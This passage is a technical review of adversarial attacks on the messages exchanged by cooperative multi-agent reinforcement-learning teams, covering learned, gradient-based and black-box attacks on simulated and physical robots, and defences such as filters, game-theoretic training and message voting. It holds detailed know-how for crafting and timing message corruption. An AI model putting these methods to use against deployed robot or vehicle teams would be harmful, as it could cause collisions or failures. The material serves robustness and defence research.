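Here $\rho$ is the probability of the sampled change under the updated policy divided by its probability under the previous one. Clipping with $c = 0.5$ removes the incentive to raise or lower that probability by more than half in one update. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the change turned out for the attacker than expected. The estimate includes the predicted value of the next situation, so a changed message can have a high advantage before the team has lost any reward.

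The penalty is weak. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the penalty in this formula is 0.1 for a change of length 10, while preventing a catch in Predator Prey is worth 10. The attacker can therefore still gain from large changes that work, and the penalty mostly discourages those that achieve nothing.

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets a hard limit instead. Its attackers alter every message in the team and can change a message differently for each receiver. With five agents and eight-number messages, a single attacker would choose $5 \times 4 \times 8 = 160$ numbers per step. Yuan and colleagues split the job among five attackers, one for each sender, which share a reward and choose 32 numbers each. These attackers cooperate, whereas Xue and colleagues assume that hijacked agents avoid coordinating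 in order to stay hidden.

### What one hijacked teammate can do

In Predator Prey with three CommNet agents, the untrained attacker's random output hardly affected the team, and Xue and colleagues conclude that random noise does not easily disrupt the team's coordination. As the attacker trained, the team's returns fell by 40% in the version without a penalty for failed catches and by 33% in the version with one.

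However, the comparison does not test the trained attacker against noise of the same size. Training did not hold the size of the changes constant, and Xue and colleagues do not report how large they were before and after, so the attacker may have learned to make bigger changes as well as better-aimed ones. A proper control would measure the trained attacker's changes and send random changes of the same size.

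The attack on TarMAC in Traffic Junction did less damage. The easy map holds up to five cars and the hard one up to 20. The attacker controlled one car's messages on both. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs, and includes the message filter described below.

| Map | No attack | Learned attack | Learned attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
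| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.75 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

On the easy map, failures rose from about one episode in 1,000 to one in eight. On the hard map, the interval for the rate under attack, about 81% to 96%, includes the unattacked rate, so the evidence for harm there is weak. One car sending false messages among 20 also has fewer chances to affect the outcome.

The third target was NDQ, a method that trains agents to send short messages. The learned attack sharply lowered the win rate in two StarCraft scenarios with three agents each. In one of them, only the Overseer, a scouting unit, can see where the enemy is, and it has to tell two fighters.

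### A filter, and an attacker retrained to beat it

Xue and colleagues defended the teams with a filter that tries to restore false messages before the receivers read them:

1. A detector reads each outgoing message and estimates the probability that it is false.
2. The filter flags the message, or lets it through, by a random draw with that probability.
3. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original.
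4. The communication protocol combines the restored and unflagged messages as usual.

During training, the defender has access to the original messages and to labels marking which messages are false. The detector learns from the labels and the team's reward, and the reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to the originals. The reconstructor also trains on genuine messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

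The filter brought CommNet's returns back close to their normal level and NDQ's win rates to about 60% and 55%. It needed both its detector and its reconstructor. The team recovered poorly when random messages replaced the reconstructor's output, or when the filter picked a sender at random instead of using the detector.

Yu and colleagues doubt that reconstruction is practical, because a useful message contains something the receivers do not know, and an attacker can replace it entirely. The recovery in the Overseer scenario is compatible with this doubt, because an attacker that adds a change to the honest message can leave the original information in the sum. If the attacker also behaves predictably, a network can learn to subtract the change. But no network could recover the enemy's position if the attacker replaced the message with one unrelated to the original.

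The filter had also trained against one fixed attacker. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train again, CommNet's returns fell by around 30% and 20% in the two Predator Prey tasks, and NDQ's win rate also dropped.

Their reply was to treat attack and defence as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender looks for the strategy $\zeta$ with the best worst case:

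$$\max_\zeta \min_\xi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi, \zeta\Big]$$

A defender's strategy can be a random mixture of several filters. Suppose filter 1 gives the team a return of 40 against attacker A and 28 against attacker B, while filter 2 gives 30 and 38. An attacker who knows which filter is in use can hold the team to 28 under filter 1 or 30 under filter 2. If the defender uses filter 1 with probability 0.4 and filter 2 otherwise, the team averages 34 against either attacker.

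The R-MACRL method builds such mixtures starting from a small set of attackers and filters. It plays every attacker against every filter and computes the best mixture for each side. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, adds both to the sets, and repeats. The process has converged when training produces no new strategies.

| System and task | Expected return, one filter | Expected return, R-MACRL |
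|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty for failed catches | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet, penalty of 0.5 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
| TarMAC, easy map | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
| TarMAC, hard map | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, three identical units | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two fighters | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |

R-MACRL did better in all six cases, but only by about 2% to 11%. With two hijacked agents in the CommNet tasks, the intervals for the two methods overlapped. The results are expected returns. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished mixture and report how far returns fell.

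### Random and learned lies under the same limits

In 2022, Sun and colleagues compared random messages with learned ones under much more equal conditions. In the original version of Food Collector, nine agents tell each other about food they find, and each receiver keeps the latest message from every sender. The attacker controls what one, two or three senders tell a single victim.

The random attacker sets each of a message's eight numbers to −1 or 1 at random. The learned attacker is trained with PPO, its reward is the negative of the victim's, and it can send any values between −1 and 1. Both control the same number of senders at every step. Because the random attacker always sends extreme values, larger changes to the messages are unlikely to be the reason if the learned attack does more harm. The learned attacker also has more information, because it sees its own surroundings and has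 trained against the victim.

Undefended agents' rewards fell drastically under attack. Under strong learned attacks, some did worse than agents trained without messages. A plausible reason is that an agent used to accurate reports explores less by itself. The victim loses 0.5 reward for every step on which it still has food to find, so when a lie keeps it in the wrong part of the field, the small losses add up to a large one over a 200-step episode.

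These figures measure the victim's reward, not the team's. The agents in this task affect each other only through messages, and the team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards, so a loss of 45 for one victim would lower the team's reward by only 5.

In a second task, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. Each distributor reports the demand it has seen, and the attackers can misreport it. Three fixed attacks alter the numbers. For a true demand of 20, 7 and 3, one shuffles the numbers at random, another swaps the highest with the lowest to give 3, 7 and 20, and the third mirrors each number around the average of 10 to give 0, 13 and 17. The learned attacker chooses its own split but must keep the total at 30. All these false reports look like ordinary demand figures and add up to the true total, so a check on the total would not catch them.

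The difference between random and learned attacks was clearest in a third task, in which nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and classify it together. They exchange learned messages of 32 numbers, and each receiver averages the eight it gets. The attacker can set each number to any value between −3 and 3. Undefended agents coped fairly well with a few random messages and began to fail badly only when many were random, for example six of the eight. Messages the attacker had learned to send caused a significant drop in performance.

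Averaging helps explain the difference. Two messages drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range typically shift each number in the average by about 0.3, in no particular direction. Two attackers who push the same way can shift each number by up to 0.75 and choose the direction of each shift.

### Learned attacks compared with gradient attacks

Neither set of experiments includes a gradient attack on the same teams. Standen and colleagues discussed the choice between learned and gradient attacks in May 2026. Learned attackers avoid wasting effort on harmless changes of action, but they can take much more time and computation, and each one works only on the environment or team it trained on.

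A two-stage attack first uses reinforcement learning to find which actions would most reduce the team's reward, then uses a gradient attack to look for a message that makes the victim take them. This simplifies the learning problem because the attacker chooses among a handful of actions instead of setting every number in a message. But the attacker needs the victim's weights, and it could still miss misleading messages that take effect only through the victim's memory.

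Standen and colleagues improved the gradient attack's objective instead, and did not compare it with a learned attacker. The 2025 study of 18 tasks ran both kinds of attack, but on observations rather than messages. It is therefore still unknown whether a learned attacker harms a team more than PGD when both may change messages by the same amount. A fair comparison would also have to account for the different information they use, since PGD uses the victim's weights and the learned attacker learns through practice.

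### Why adversarial training failed here

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from small changes to the vehicles' feature maps. But when Sun and colleagues tried it against learned attackers that could rewrite whole messages, the agents were no more robust than undefended ones.

Sun and colleagues trained the victim and two attackers in turn. In the food task, each side learned for 200 rounds while the other stayed fixed, and this cycle ran for ten iterations. They suggest three reasons for the failure: the large number of agents, the victim's uncertainty about which senders were lying, and the size of the changes. With eight senders there are 28 possible pairs of liars. Within the permitted range, a false message can also be identical to an honest one, so the victim can't learn a fixed rule for recognising it.

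Large changes are probably not the whole explanation, because adversarial training helped the five-agent teams of Yu and colleagues even under strong attacks of unlimited size. Those attacks targeted only the next action, however, and each agent had four incoming messages to judge instead of eight.

Training against one attacker at a time has the same weakness as the single message filter, because the agents may adapt to that attacker and remain vulnerable to others. Yuan and colleagues therefore train agents against a population of attackers. An evolutionary method keeps attackers that do a lot of damage and behave differently from each other, and the agents and the population take turns to improve. Yuan and colleagues report that their method is at least as robust as others on several tasks, including Traffic Junction and StarCraft. However, their attackers work under the hard limit on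 size, and Yuan and colleagues argue that robustness is almost impossible if an attacker can change every message without limit.

### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues instead allow unlimited changes, but only to a minority of messages. Their defence, the ablated message ensemble, trains each agent to act on its own observations and $k$ randomly chosen messages. After training, the agent computes an action for every group of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common action or, if actions are continuous, the median of each component of the action.

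With nine agents, the victim receives eight messages, which form $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ pairs. If two senders are lying, the six honest ones form $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs, a majority, but if three are lying, the five honest ones form only $\binom{5}{2} = 10$. The table shows how this count changes with group size.

| Messages per group | All groups | Clean, one attacker | Clean, two attackers | Clean, three attackers |
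|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

Sun and colleagues used groups of two messages, the largest size for which most groups contain no attacker's message when there are two attackers. Single messages would protect against three attackers, but each vote would then use less information.

For continuous actions, a clean majority ensures that each number in the median action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean groups recommend. If those groups recommend driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if half of them recommend passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, an action in between could hit the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such intermediate actions can be unsafe in extreme cases.

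For discrete actions, a clean majority is not enough, because the clean pairs may disagree. If eight of the 15 clean pairs vote for north and seven for north-east, two attackers who control the other 13 votes can make south win. The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to have more votes than the attackers could influence, which here means at least 14 out of 28, so that at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step.

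If the condition always holds, the team has a guarantee for the whole episode, whatever method the attacker uses:

$$\min_{\text{attacked episodes}} \text{reward of the ensemble} \;\ge\; \min_{\text{clean episodes}} \text{reward with random groups}$$

The right-hand side is the lowest possible reward from any run of clean groups, not the average, so the guarantee is useful only if even that reward is fairly high.

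The corresponding result for continuous actions is weaker. Let $\hat V$ be the expected reward with random clean groups, and $V_{\max}$ the largest size that any expected reward can have. Under attack, the ensemble's expected reward is at least

$$\hat V - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can differ between actions in the permitted range. If the agent's acceleration exactly determines where it goes next, any two accelerations lead to different states and $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2. For any discount factor of at least one half, the possible loss is then at least $2V_{\max}$, as large as any loss could be, and the bound guarantees nothing.

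In the experiments, the ensemble did better than its theory guarantees. Its reward with one or two attackers stayed close to its reward with none. With three attackers, where the guarantee no longer holds, it still did better than the undefended and adversarially trained agents. The theory assumes that a false message controls the vote of every pair of messages that includes it, but an honest message in the same pair can limit the damage.

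Checking 28 pairs takes 28 passes through the network at every step. Sampling only some of the pairs reduces this computation, and even one random pair did better than no defence under attack. With two attackers, that pair contains no false messages 54% of the time, whereas an undefended agent always reads both false messages. The guarantee improves slowly with more samples, and with five random pairs, the chance that most are free of false messages is only 57%.

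### When only one teammate knows

Voting protects against a single liar by ignoring a report that only one agent makes, so it can also ignore the only teammate who has found something. In a team of nine, one informed sender appears in seven of the 28 pairs of senders that vote. Two informed senders appear in 13 pairs, as many as two attackers would, and it takes three to reach a majority. A single sender's report can still win if the other pairs split their votes among many directions, but not if they agree on one.

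How much this matters depends on the task. The distributors all sample the same pool of buyers, so any two reports contain much the same information as the rest. In the food task, only one teammate may have seen the victim's food, and Sun and colleagues found that using larger groups of messages earned more reward when nobody was attacking. Yu and colleagues attribute the ensemble's slow times in their tests without an attack to the same effect. To keep most votes free of one attacker's influence in a five-agent team, the ensemble must base each vote on a single message, so if only one agent knows a treasure's location, its message affects just one vote in four.

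Sun and colleagues also propose using disagreement to find attackers. The agent works out which action each message recommends by itself and measures its distance from the median recommendation. In a test with two hijacked senders and six honest ones, the hijacked pair stood out clearly. Removing an attacker before the vote lets the agent use larger groups of messages. With 30 agents and three attackers, a group can have at most five messages if most groups are to contain none from an attacker. Correctly removing one attacker raises that limit to eight. But an honest agent with information the others lack will also recommend something unusual, so the check could remove that agent too.

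The guarantee doesn't help small teams, because it holds only when fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages are false. In the three-agent teams that Xue and colleagues attacked, each agent receives two messages, so one malicious agent controls half of what each teammate receives.

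## Attacks without access to the agents' networks

FGSM and PGD need the weights of the victim's network, which a team's owner can keep secret. An attacker may still be able to record the agents' observations, messages and actions, and train copies of the agents on the recordings. Unlike the vehicle attacker's first substitute network, these copies train on the team's real messages, so they have to learn the code those messages use.

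### Learning an attack from recordings

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on teams whose agents send each other 16-bit messages. The attacker intercepts the messages and can flip any bit, but it has no access to the agents' network weights or a record of their rewards, and it does not train against the team. Xue and colleagues' learned attacker had to play many episodes with its victims, which Wu and colleagues argue anyone watching the system would easily detect.

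Their method has four parts:

1. The attacker trains an imitation policy for each agent, which learns to predict the agent's recorded action from its observation and incoming messages. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the recorded inputs helps the imitation respond to small changes as the real agent would.
2. It infers a reward from the agents' behaviour.
3. It trains a critic, a network that estimates how much of this reward will follow from a given set of observations and actions.
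4. It trains an attack policy that reads all the observations and messages and decides which bits to flip. The altered messages go through the imitation policies, and the critic scores the actions that result.

For $N$ agents with imitation policies $\tilde\pi_j$, the inferred reward is

$$r^{adv} = -\frac1N \sum_j \log \tilde\pi_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j)$$

The attacker earns more reward when the agents do things they would rarely do. An action that an agent takes 90% of the time earns the attacker 0.1, and one that it takes 5% of the time earns 3.0. The formula is based on the assumption that a trained team mostly does what earns it reward, so unusual actions are bad. It gives the attacker the same reward for a harmless action as for a disastrous one if both are equally rare. The recordings also contain mostly good play, so the critic has to extrapolate to the bad actions that the attack provokes.

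This attacker never sees the networks, but it needs every agent's current observation during the attack, as well as the recorded ones. It may also need a lot of data. The imitation policies stopped improving before episode 5,000, which could mean several hundred thousand steps at 100 steps per episode. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the team might notice someone collecting this much information.

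### Making a bit flip differentiable

To train the attack policy, the algorithm works backwards from the critic's score, through the imitation policies and the altered message, to the policy's output. A bit flip would break this chain. The policy either flips a bit or leaves it alone, so there is no small change in its output whose effect the algorithm could measure. Wu and colleagues therefore let the policy output a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for each bit $m$, and compute the altered bit as

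$$\hat m = \delta(1-m) + (1-\delta)m$$

The bit is unchanged when $\delta = 0$ and flips when $\delta = 1$. Values of $\delta$ between these give a value between 0 and 1, so the formula gives 0.7 for $m = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. The slope with respect to $\delta$ is $1 - 2m$, which is +1 for a bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1. If the critic's score would rise as a 1 moved towards 0, the algorithm raises $\delta$ for that bit. A penalty on the sum of the $\delta$ values discourages needless flips.

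The policy could instead output the altered message directly, but then it would have to reproduce every bit that should stay the same. In two of the three test tasks, a direct version flipped 38.7% and 65% of the bits, compared with 7.5% and 28.3% for the flipping version, and did less harm per flipped bit.

### Random flips of the same number of bits

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated tasks, in which agents earn reward by reaching a target:

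- In **Predator-Capture-Prey**, three predators see everything and send messages to two capture agents, which can't see any other agent and have to catch the prey.
- In **partially observable Predator-Prey**, four predators chase the prey, and each sees it only within a certain distance.
- In **Speaker-Listener**, a speaker has to tell a listener which of three coloured targets to go to.

As a control, they flipped the same number of bits at random. After 3,000 episodes of training, they gradually increased the penalty for flips so that the attacker flipped fewer bits. They tested successive versions for 50 episodes each. The learned attack did more harm than random flips throughout, although the gap narrowed as the number of flips fell. Both attacks flipped the same number of bits, so the gap must come from which bits the attacker flipped and when.

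The table gives the harm per flipped bit, which is the reward lost divided by the number of flips. The last column is for a white-box version of the attack, which used the agents' true networks and rewards in training.

| Task | Learned flips | Random flips | Learned flips, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Capture-Prey | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Partially observable Predator-Prey | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
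| Speaker-Listener | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

For numerical stability, the calculation divides by 3 whenever the attacker flips fewer than three bits. In Speaker-Listener, the attack flipped an average of 1.3 of the 16 bits (about 8%), so the actual harm per flip was probably higher than the table shows.

In partially observable Predator-Prey, random flips had almost no effect, however many bits they changed. Wu and colleagues explain that these predators also rely on their own sight, so irregular errors in the messages do not confuse them much. Under the learned attack, however, the predators ignored the prey even when they could see it.

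Random flips also did little harm per bit to the capture agents, which depend entirely on messages. All three predators report on the same prey, so random errors in one message may do little damage while the others remain mostly correct.

Hiding the networks and rewards from the attacker barely weakened the attack in the first two tasks. In Speaker-Listener, the attack without access kept about two thirds of the white-box version's advantage over random flips, but this estimate is rough because the scores varied widely. The comparison also tests only one method, with and without access, so a stronger white-box attack might beat both versions.

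The imitations don't have to be fully up to date either. When Wu and colleagues trained the team for another 10,000 episodes without updating the attacker, the attack became only slightly less effective.

Neither kind of flip was subject to error checking. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even, but this would miss any even number of flips. Hu and colleagues describe how, in practical digital networks, each packet carries an error-detecting code and the receiver discards packets that fail the check. Most messages with random flips would then be lost. An attacker who can rewrite the whole packet could recompute the code, so the receiver would accept the altered packet.

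### Physical robots, and two percentages

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that people can use remotely for research. Real collisions are forbidden there, so the researchers recorded the robots' paths and counted a collision whenever circles drawn around two robots overlapped. The results are averages over three episodes per task.

| Task | Reward, learned flips | Reward, random flips | Collisions with target, learned flips | Collisions with target, random flips |
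|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Capture-Prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Partially observable Predator-Prey | −0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Speaker-Listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The second row averages the results for the four robots. The published average for the learned attack in that task repeats the Predator-Capture-Prey figures and does not match the individual robots' results.

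The learned attack did more harm than random flips in every task, so its advantage carried over from simulation to real robots. Wu and colleagues do not report how the robots performed without an attack, so the test does not show how much total damage either kind of flip did.

The paper gives two headline percentages for the drop in reward relative to a baseline. The 465% figure is for the simulated tasks, and the paper does not show how it was calculated. The 201% figure is for the physical robots and compares learned flips with an equal number of random ones, but the abstract quotes it without linking it to the robots.

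Neither percentage measures the size of the harm well, because these rewards can be negative or close to zero. The drop from −0.21 to −0.43 in Speaker-Listener counts as 105%, and the drop from −0.18 to −0.71 in Predator-Capture-Prey as 294%. Those two average about 200%. In the remaining task, the reward under random flips was so close to zero that the same calculation gives a drop of several thousand per cent.

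### An attacker that knows only its own agent

An attacker who hijacks one agent also gets that agent's network. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma and Li (2023) use the hijacked agent as a stand-in for its teammates. The attacker works out which change to an incoming message would most mislead the hijacked agent, then adds that change to that agent's outgoing message.

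Timing is a complication. All agents send their messages at once, so the attacker has to choose its own before it has seen the others. It uses the messages from the previous step instead, on the assumption that they have not changed much. With $n$ agents and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the change to each number, hijacked agent $i$ sends

$$\hat m_i^t = m_i^t - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{m_j} \log \pi(a^* \mid o_i^t, m_{-i}^{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

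where $a^*$ is the action that its own network prefers and $m_{-i}^{t-1}$ stands for the messages it received at the previous step. This is FGSM applied to each incoming message and averaged over the senders. The published formula has a plus sign, which would make the preferred action more likely, but the stated aim requires a minus.

Ma and Li tested the attack on two CommNet agents searching for stationary prey on a three-by-three grid. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attack cut the win rate from 100% to 72.8%. Xue and colleagues' learned attack, under the same limit, cut the win rate only to 98.0%.

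This is a rare direct comparison of a gradient attack and a learned attack that make changes of equal size, but it covers only one very small task. Xue and colleagues designed their learned attacker to make larger changes under a weak penalty, so the hard limit may have made it less effective. The comparison also lacks a random control, so the attacks' advantage over random changes is unknown.

The attacker may also know more than the term "grey-box" suggests. Ma and Li's notation gives all agents' policies the same weights, and if the agents do share weights, the hijacked agent's network is also the victim's. The attacker still can't see the victim's observation. On a three-by-three grid, the two agents' situations may be similar enough for a change that misleads one to mislead the other. In a larger team whose members have different roles, the hijacked agent would probably be a less accurate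 stand-in for the victim.

### Observation attacks that need less information

Some attacks on observations need much less information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first released in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, studies attackers who don't have enough data to imitate the agents. It presents two attacks that try to make teammates perceive different situations. For example, two agents that have to intercept a target may be made to see it in different places.

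The first, called Misalign, can read and change the agents' observations but does not see their actions. The attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. It then uses PGD to find the small changes that make the prediction fail most badly:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac1n \sum_i \big\lVert f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

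This attack computes a gradient through the attacker's own network, which can be trained on as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations.

The second attack, called Hadamard, is for an attacker who can change the observations but cannot read them. It adds a pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ to each agent's observation, with every pair of patterns perpendicular. For two agents whose observations have four numbers each, the signs could be (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −).

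The study tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents forage for food, six with warehouse robots and six in StarCraft. It compared them with a white-box PGD attack, an attack on imitation policies trained from 5,000 steps, and five kinds of random noise. All had the same limit $\varepsilon$. At each $\varepsilon$, the study counted only the most harmful kind of noise, which makes the noise a demanding control.

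One of the two new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack in six of the ten foraging tasks. Misalign beat the imitation attack at many sizes in five of the six StarCraft scenarios and came close to the white-box attack in two. These results appear only as plots, which are not precise enough to show how much of the white-box attack's advantage the new attacks achieved.

Hadamard consistently did more harm than the most harmful noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but only slightly more in three StarCraft scenarios. In the smaller foraging tasks, it did more harm even though it changed only 8 of the 15 numbers in each observation, while noise could change all of them. Hadamard may be more harmful partly because its formula gives the same pattern at every step, so its errors do not cancel over time as those from noise redrawn at each step do. One of the five kinds of noise also persisted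 from step to step, but this only partly controls for the difference.

Slower teamwork can matter even when the team finishes its task. In one foraging task that required all agents to act together, Misalign lengthened episodes by 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 189% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. In another task, small changes shortened episodes by up to 10%.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker more information. The attacker learns to imitate the agents from recorded observations and actions. It also learns which agent to mislead at each step and which action to induce, for which it needs the state of the environment and the team's reward. During its training, it can take control of agents.

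Chen and colleagues compared their attack with random changes to every agent's observation. The attack altered one agent's observation at a time, and its largest changes were less than half as big, yet it did more harm in six of eight tasks. Random changes did slightly more harm in the other two, the StarCraft scenarios with the largest teams. The attack also did more harm in every task than a white-box method that always targeted the same agent, so choosing the victim and action well can matter more than having access to the victim's weights.

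An attacker who applied these methods to messages would be in a weaker position, because the victim's own observation stays clean. Misalign also creates the kind of disagreement that a filter like Mitchell and colleagues' is designed to detect, and the study did not test it against any defence.

### Access and gain over chance

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Harm compared with random changes |
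|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, on messages | All observations, messages and actions | 0.04 to 0.10 more reward lost per flipped bit, with equal numbers of flips |
| Ma and Li, on messages | One agent's network, observations and incoming messages | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, on observations | Observations, actions, state and reward, plus control of agents during training | More in six of eight tasks, with smaller changes to fewer agents |
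| Misalign, on observations | Observations | Shown only in plots |
| Hadamard, on observations | Only the ability to add changes | More in foraging and warehouse tasks, about equal in three StarCraft scenarios |

Only Wu and colleagues compared an attack on messages with random changes of the same size. Their attacker could read everything the agents saw and sent, and keeping the networks' weights secret did little to hinder it. Encrypting the observations and messages would probably hinder it more, because it could then neither train its imitations of the agents nor choose which bits to flip. Encryption would not stop Ma and Li's attacker, which sends false messages from inside the team.

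## Choosing which message to attack, and when

Most of the attacks described so far change messages at every step or at random moments. An attacker who can change only a few messages does better by choosing them carefully. In May 2026, Standen and colleagues studied which agent to mislead, which of that agent's messages to alter and when, using white-box attacks on one victim at a time.

All the attacks in the experiment use PGD with the same limit on the size of a change, so the results show how much gradient attacks differ from one another. The experiment does not include random noise, so it cannot show how much more effective any of the attacks is than noise.

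### Waiting for the moment that matters

The idea of timing an attack comes from work on single agents. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from the video game Pong. A wrong move costs the agent nothing while the ball is far from its paddle, but makes it miss when the ball is close. Their attacker therefore waits until the agent strongly prefers one action:

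$$\max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and a higher threshold $\beta$ means fewer attacks. In five Atari games, this attacker made about a quarter as many attacks as one that attacked at every step, and reduced the reward as much. It altered what the agent saw rather than messages.

Standen and colleagues extended this rule and five others to teams. Each rule computes a score from the values $Q(a)$ that an agent assigns to its actions. The attacker misleads the agent with the highest score, but only when that score passes a threshold.

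| Timing rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Best-to-worst gap | Highest value minus lowest |
| Top-two gap | Highest value minus second highest |
| Highest value | Highest value |
| Ratio | Highest value divided by (1 + lowest value) |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the values |
| Skew | 3 × (mean − median) ÷ standard deviation |

These six served as baselines. Each used randomly selected messages and the untargeted loss, which only makes the victim's best action less likely.

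### Two losses that aim for worse actions

The untargeted loss treats every alternative action as equally good for the attacker. If a predator can reach its prey equally fast by going north or east, an attack that turns it from north to east achieves nothing.

The maximum loss instead raises the probability of the action that the victim rates worst, $a_{\text{worst}}$:

$$L_{\max} = \log \frac{e^{Q(a_{\text{worst}})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(a)}}$$

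The published formula has the largest gap in value in the numerator, but the stated aim requires the value of the worst action itself. Lin and colleagues had already used the Carlini–Wagner attack in 2017 to try to make the agent take its least preferred action. The worst action may be hard to induce, so an attack that targets it may fail altogether.

The weighted loss is a compromise. It raises the probability of every action in proportion to how much worse than the best one the victim rates it, $D(a) = \max Q - Q(a)$:

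$$L_{w} = \frac{1}{\sum_a D(a)} \sum_a D(a) \log \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

Suppose a victim values four actions at 10, 9, 4 and 2. Their gaps from the best are 0, 1, 6 and 8, so the weights are 0, 0.07, 0.40 and 0.53. The maximum loss counts only the last action. The weighted loss gives the third action nearly as much weight as the fourth, which helps if the message can induce the third but not the fourth. Under the untargeted loss, inducing the second action would be enough, though it loses the team only 1.

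### Gradient size as a guide

Standen and colleagues' own attacks use the gradient to choose the messages, the victim and the moment. For each agent $i$ and each sender $j$, the attacker computes how strongly the loss responds to every number in the message, ignores the signs and adds up the results:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ijk}} \right|$$

If the attacker may change two messages per step, it adds up the two highest scores among each agent's incoming messages. Suppose one agent's messages score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another's score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The totals are 1.4 and 1.2, so the attacker targets the first agent's messages scoring 0.9 and 0.5. It attacks now if its threshold is 1.3 but waits if it is 1.5.

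This requires much less computation than training an attacker, because it takes only one gradient calculation per agent. But the attacker needs every agent's current inputs, not just the victim's.

The score also doesn't fully match the limit on the attack. It sums the absolute values of the gradients, which measures how much an attacker could raise the loss if each number in the message had its own limit, but the experiment limits the length of the whole change. For example, a message with gradients of 0.3 for each of four numbers scores 1.2, while one with gradients of 1, 0, 0 and 0 scores 1. But a short change of fixed length would raise the loss more in the second message, by 1 per unit of length compared with 0.6 in the first.

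Ranking messages one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. If two teammates report the same obstacle and either report is enough to make a car brake, changing one may have no effect while changing both causes a crash. The gradient for each message could then be small even though the pair is critical.

### Five games and three attack rates

The experiment covers five environments: a navigation game, Predator Prey with and without diagonal moves, and a small and a large Traffic Junction. The navigation and Predator Prey teams each have three agents. The small junction has one intersection and up to five cars, and the large one has four intersections and up to 20 cars.

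In each environment, Standen and colleagues attacked one team whose agents shared their full observations and another whose agents communicated with RIAL's discrete symbols. PGD took 20 steps of 0.1 within the limit of 1, which they chose after testing a range of sizes.

The attack rates of 25%, 50% and 75% are approximate because Standen and colleagues set each threshold using episodes without attacks, and the attacks themselves changed how often the scores passed it. They therefore grouped results into bins 12.5 percentage points wide. If the bins are centred on the nominal rates, the lowest covers attacks on 19% to 31% of steps, so one attack could occur up to two thirds more often than another in the same bin. In the highest bin, the difference could be at most about 18%.

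### Every action changed, almost no harm

The earlier comparison of two attacks on the small junction showed that changing more actions does not necessarily do more harm. The table adds the other attacks, again for cars that shared their observations and at the highest attack rate. "Gradient" means the attacker used gradient size to choose the messages, the victim and the time of attack.

| Attack | Attacked actions changed | Collisions per episode | Reward |
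|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | −1.33 |
| Ratio | 100% | 0.01 | −1.48 |
| Skew | 100% | 0.03 | −1.59 |
| Highest value | 92% | 0.20 | −3.65 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 54% | 1.48 | −16.64 |
| Gradient, weighted loss | 63% | 1.63 | −18.09 |
| Gradient, maximum loss | 63% | 1.64 | −18.3 |

Collisions account for nearly all the damage from the last three attacks. The ratio rule cost the team only 0.15, mostly in extra waiting.

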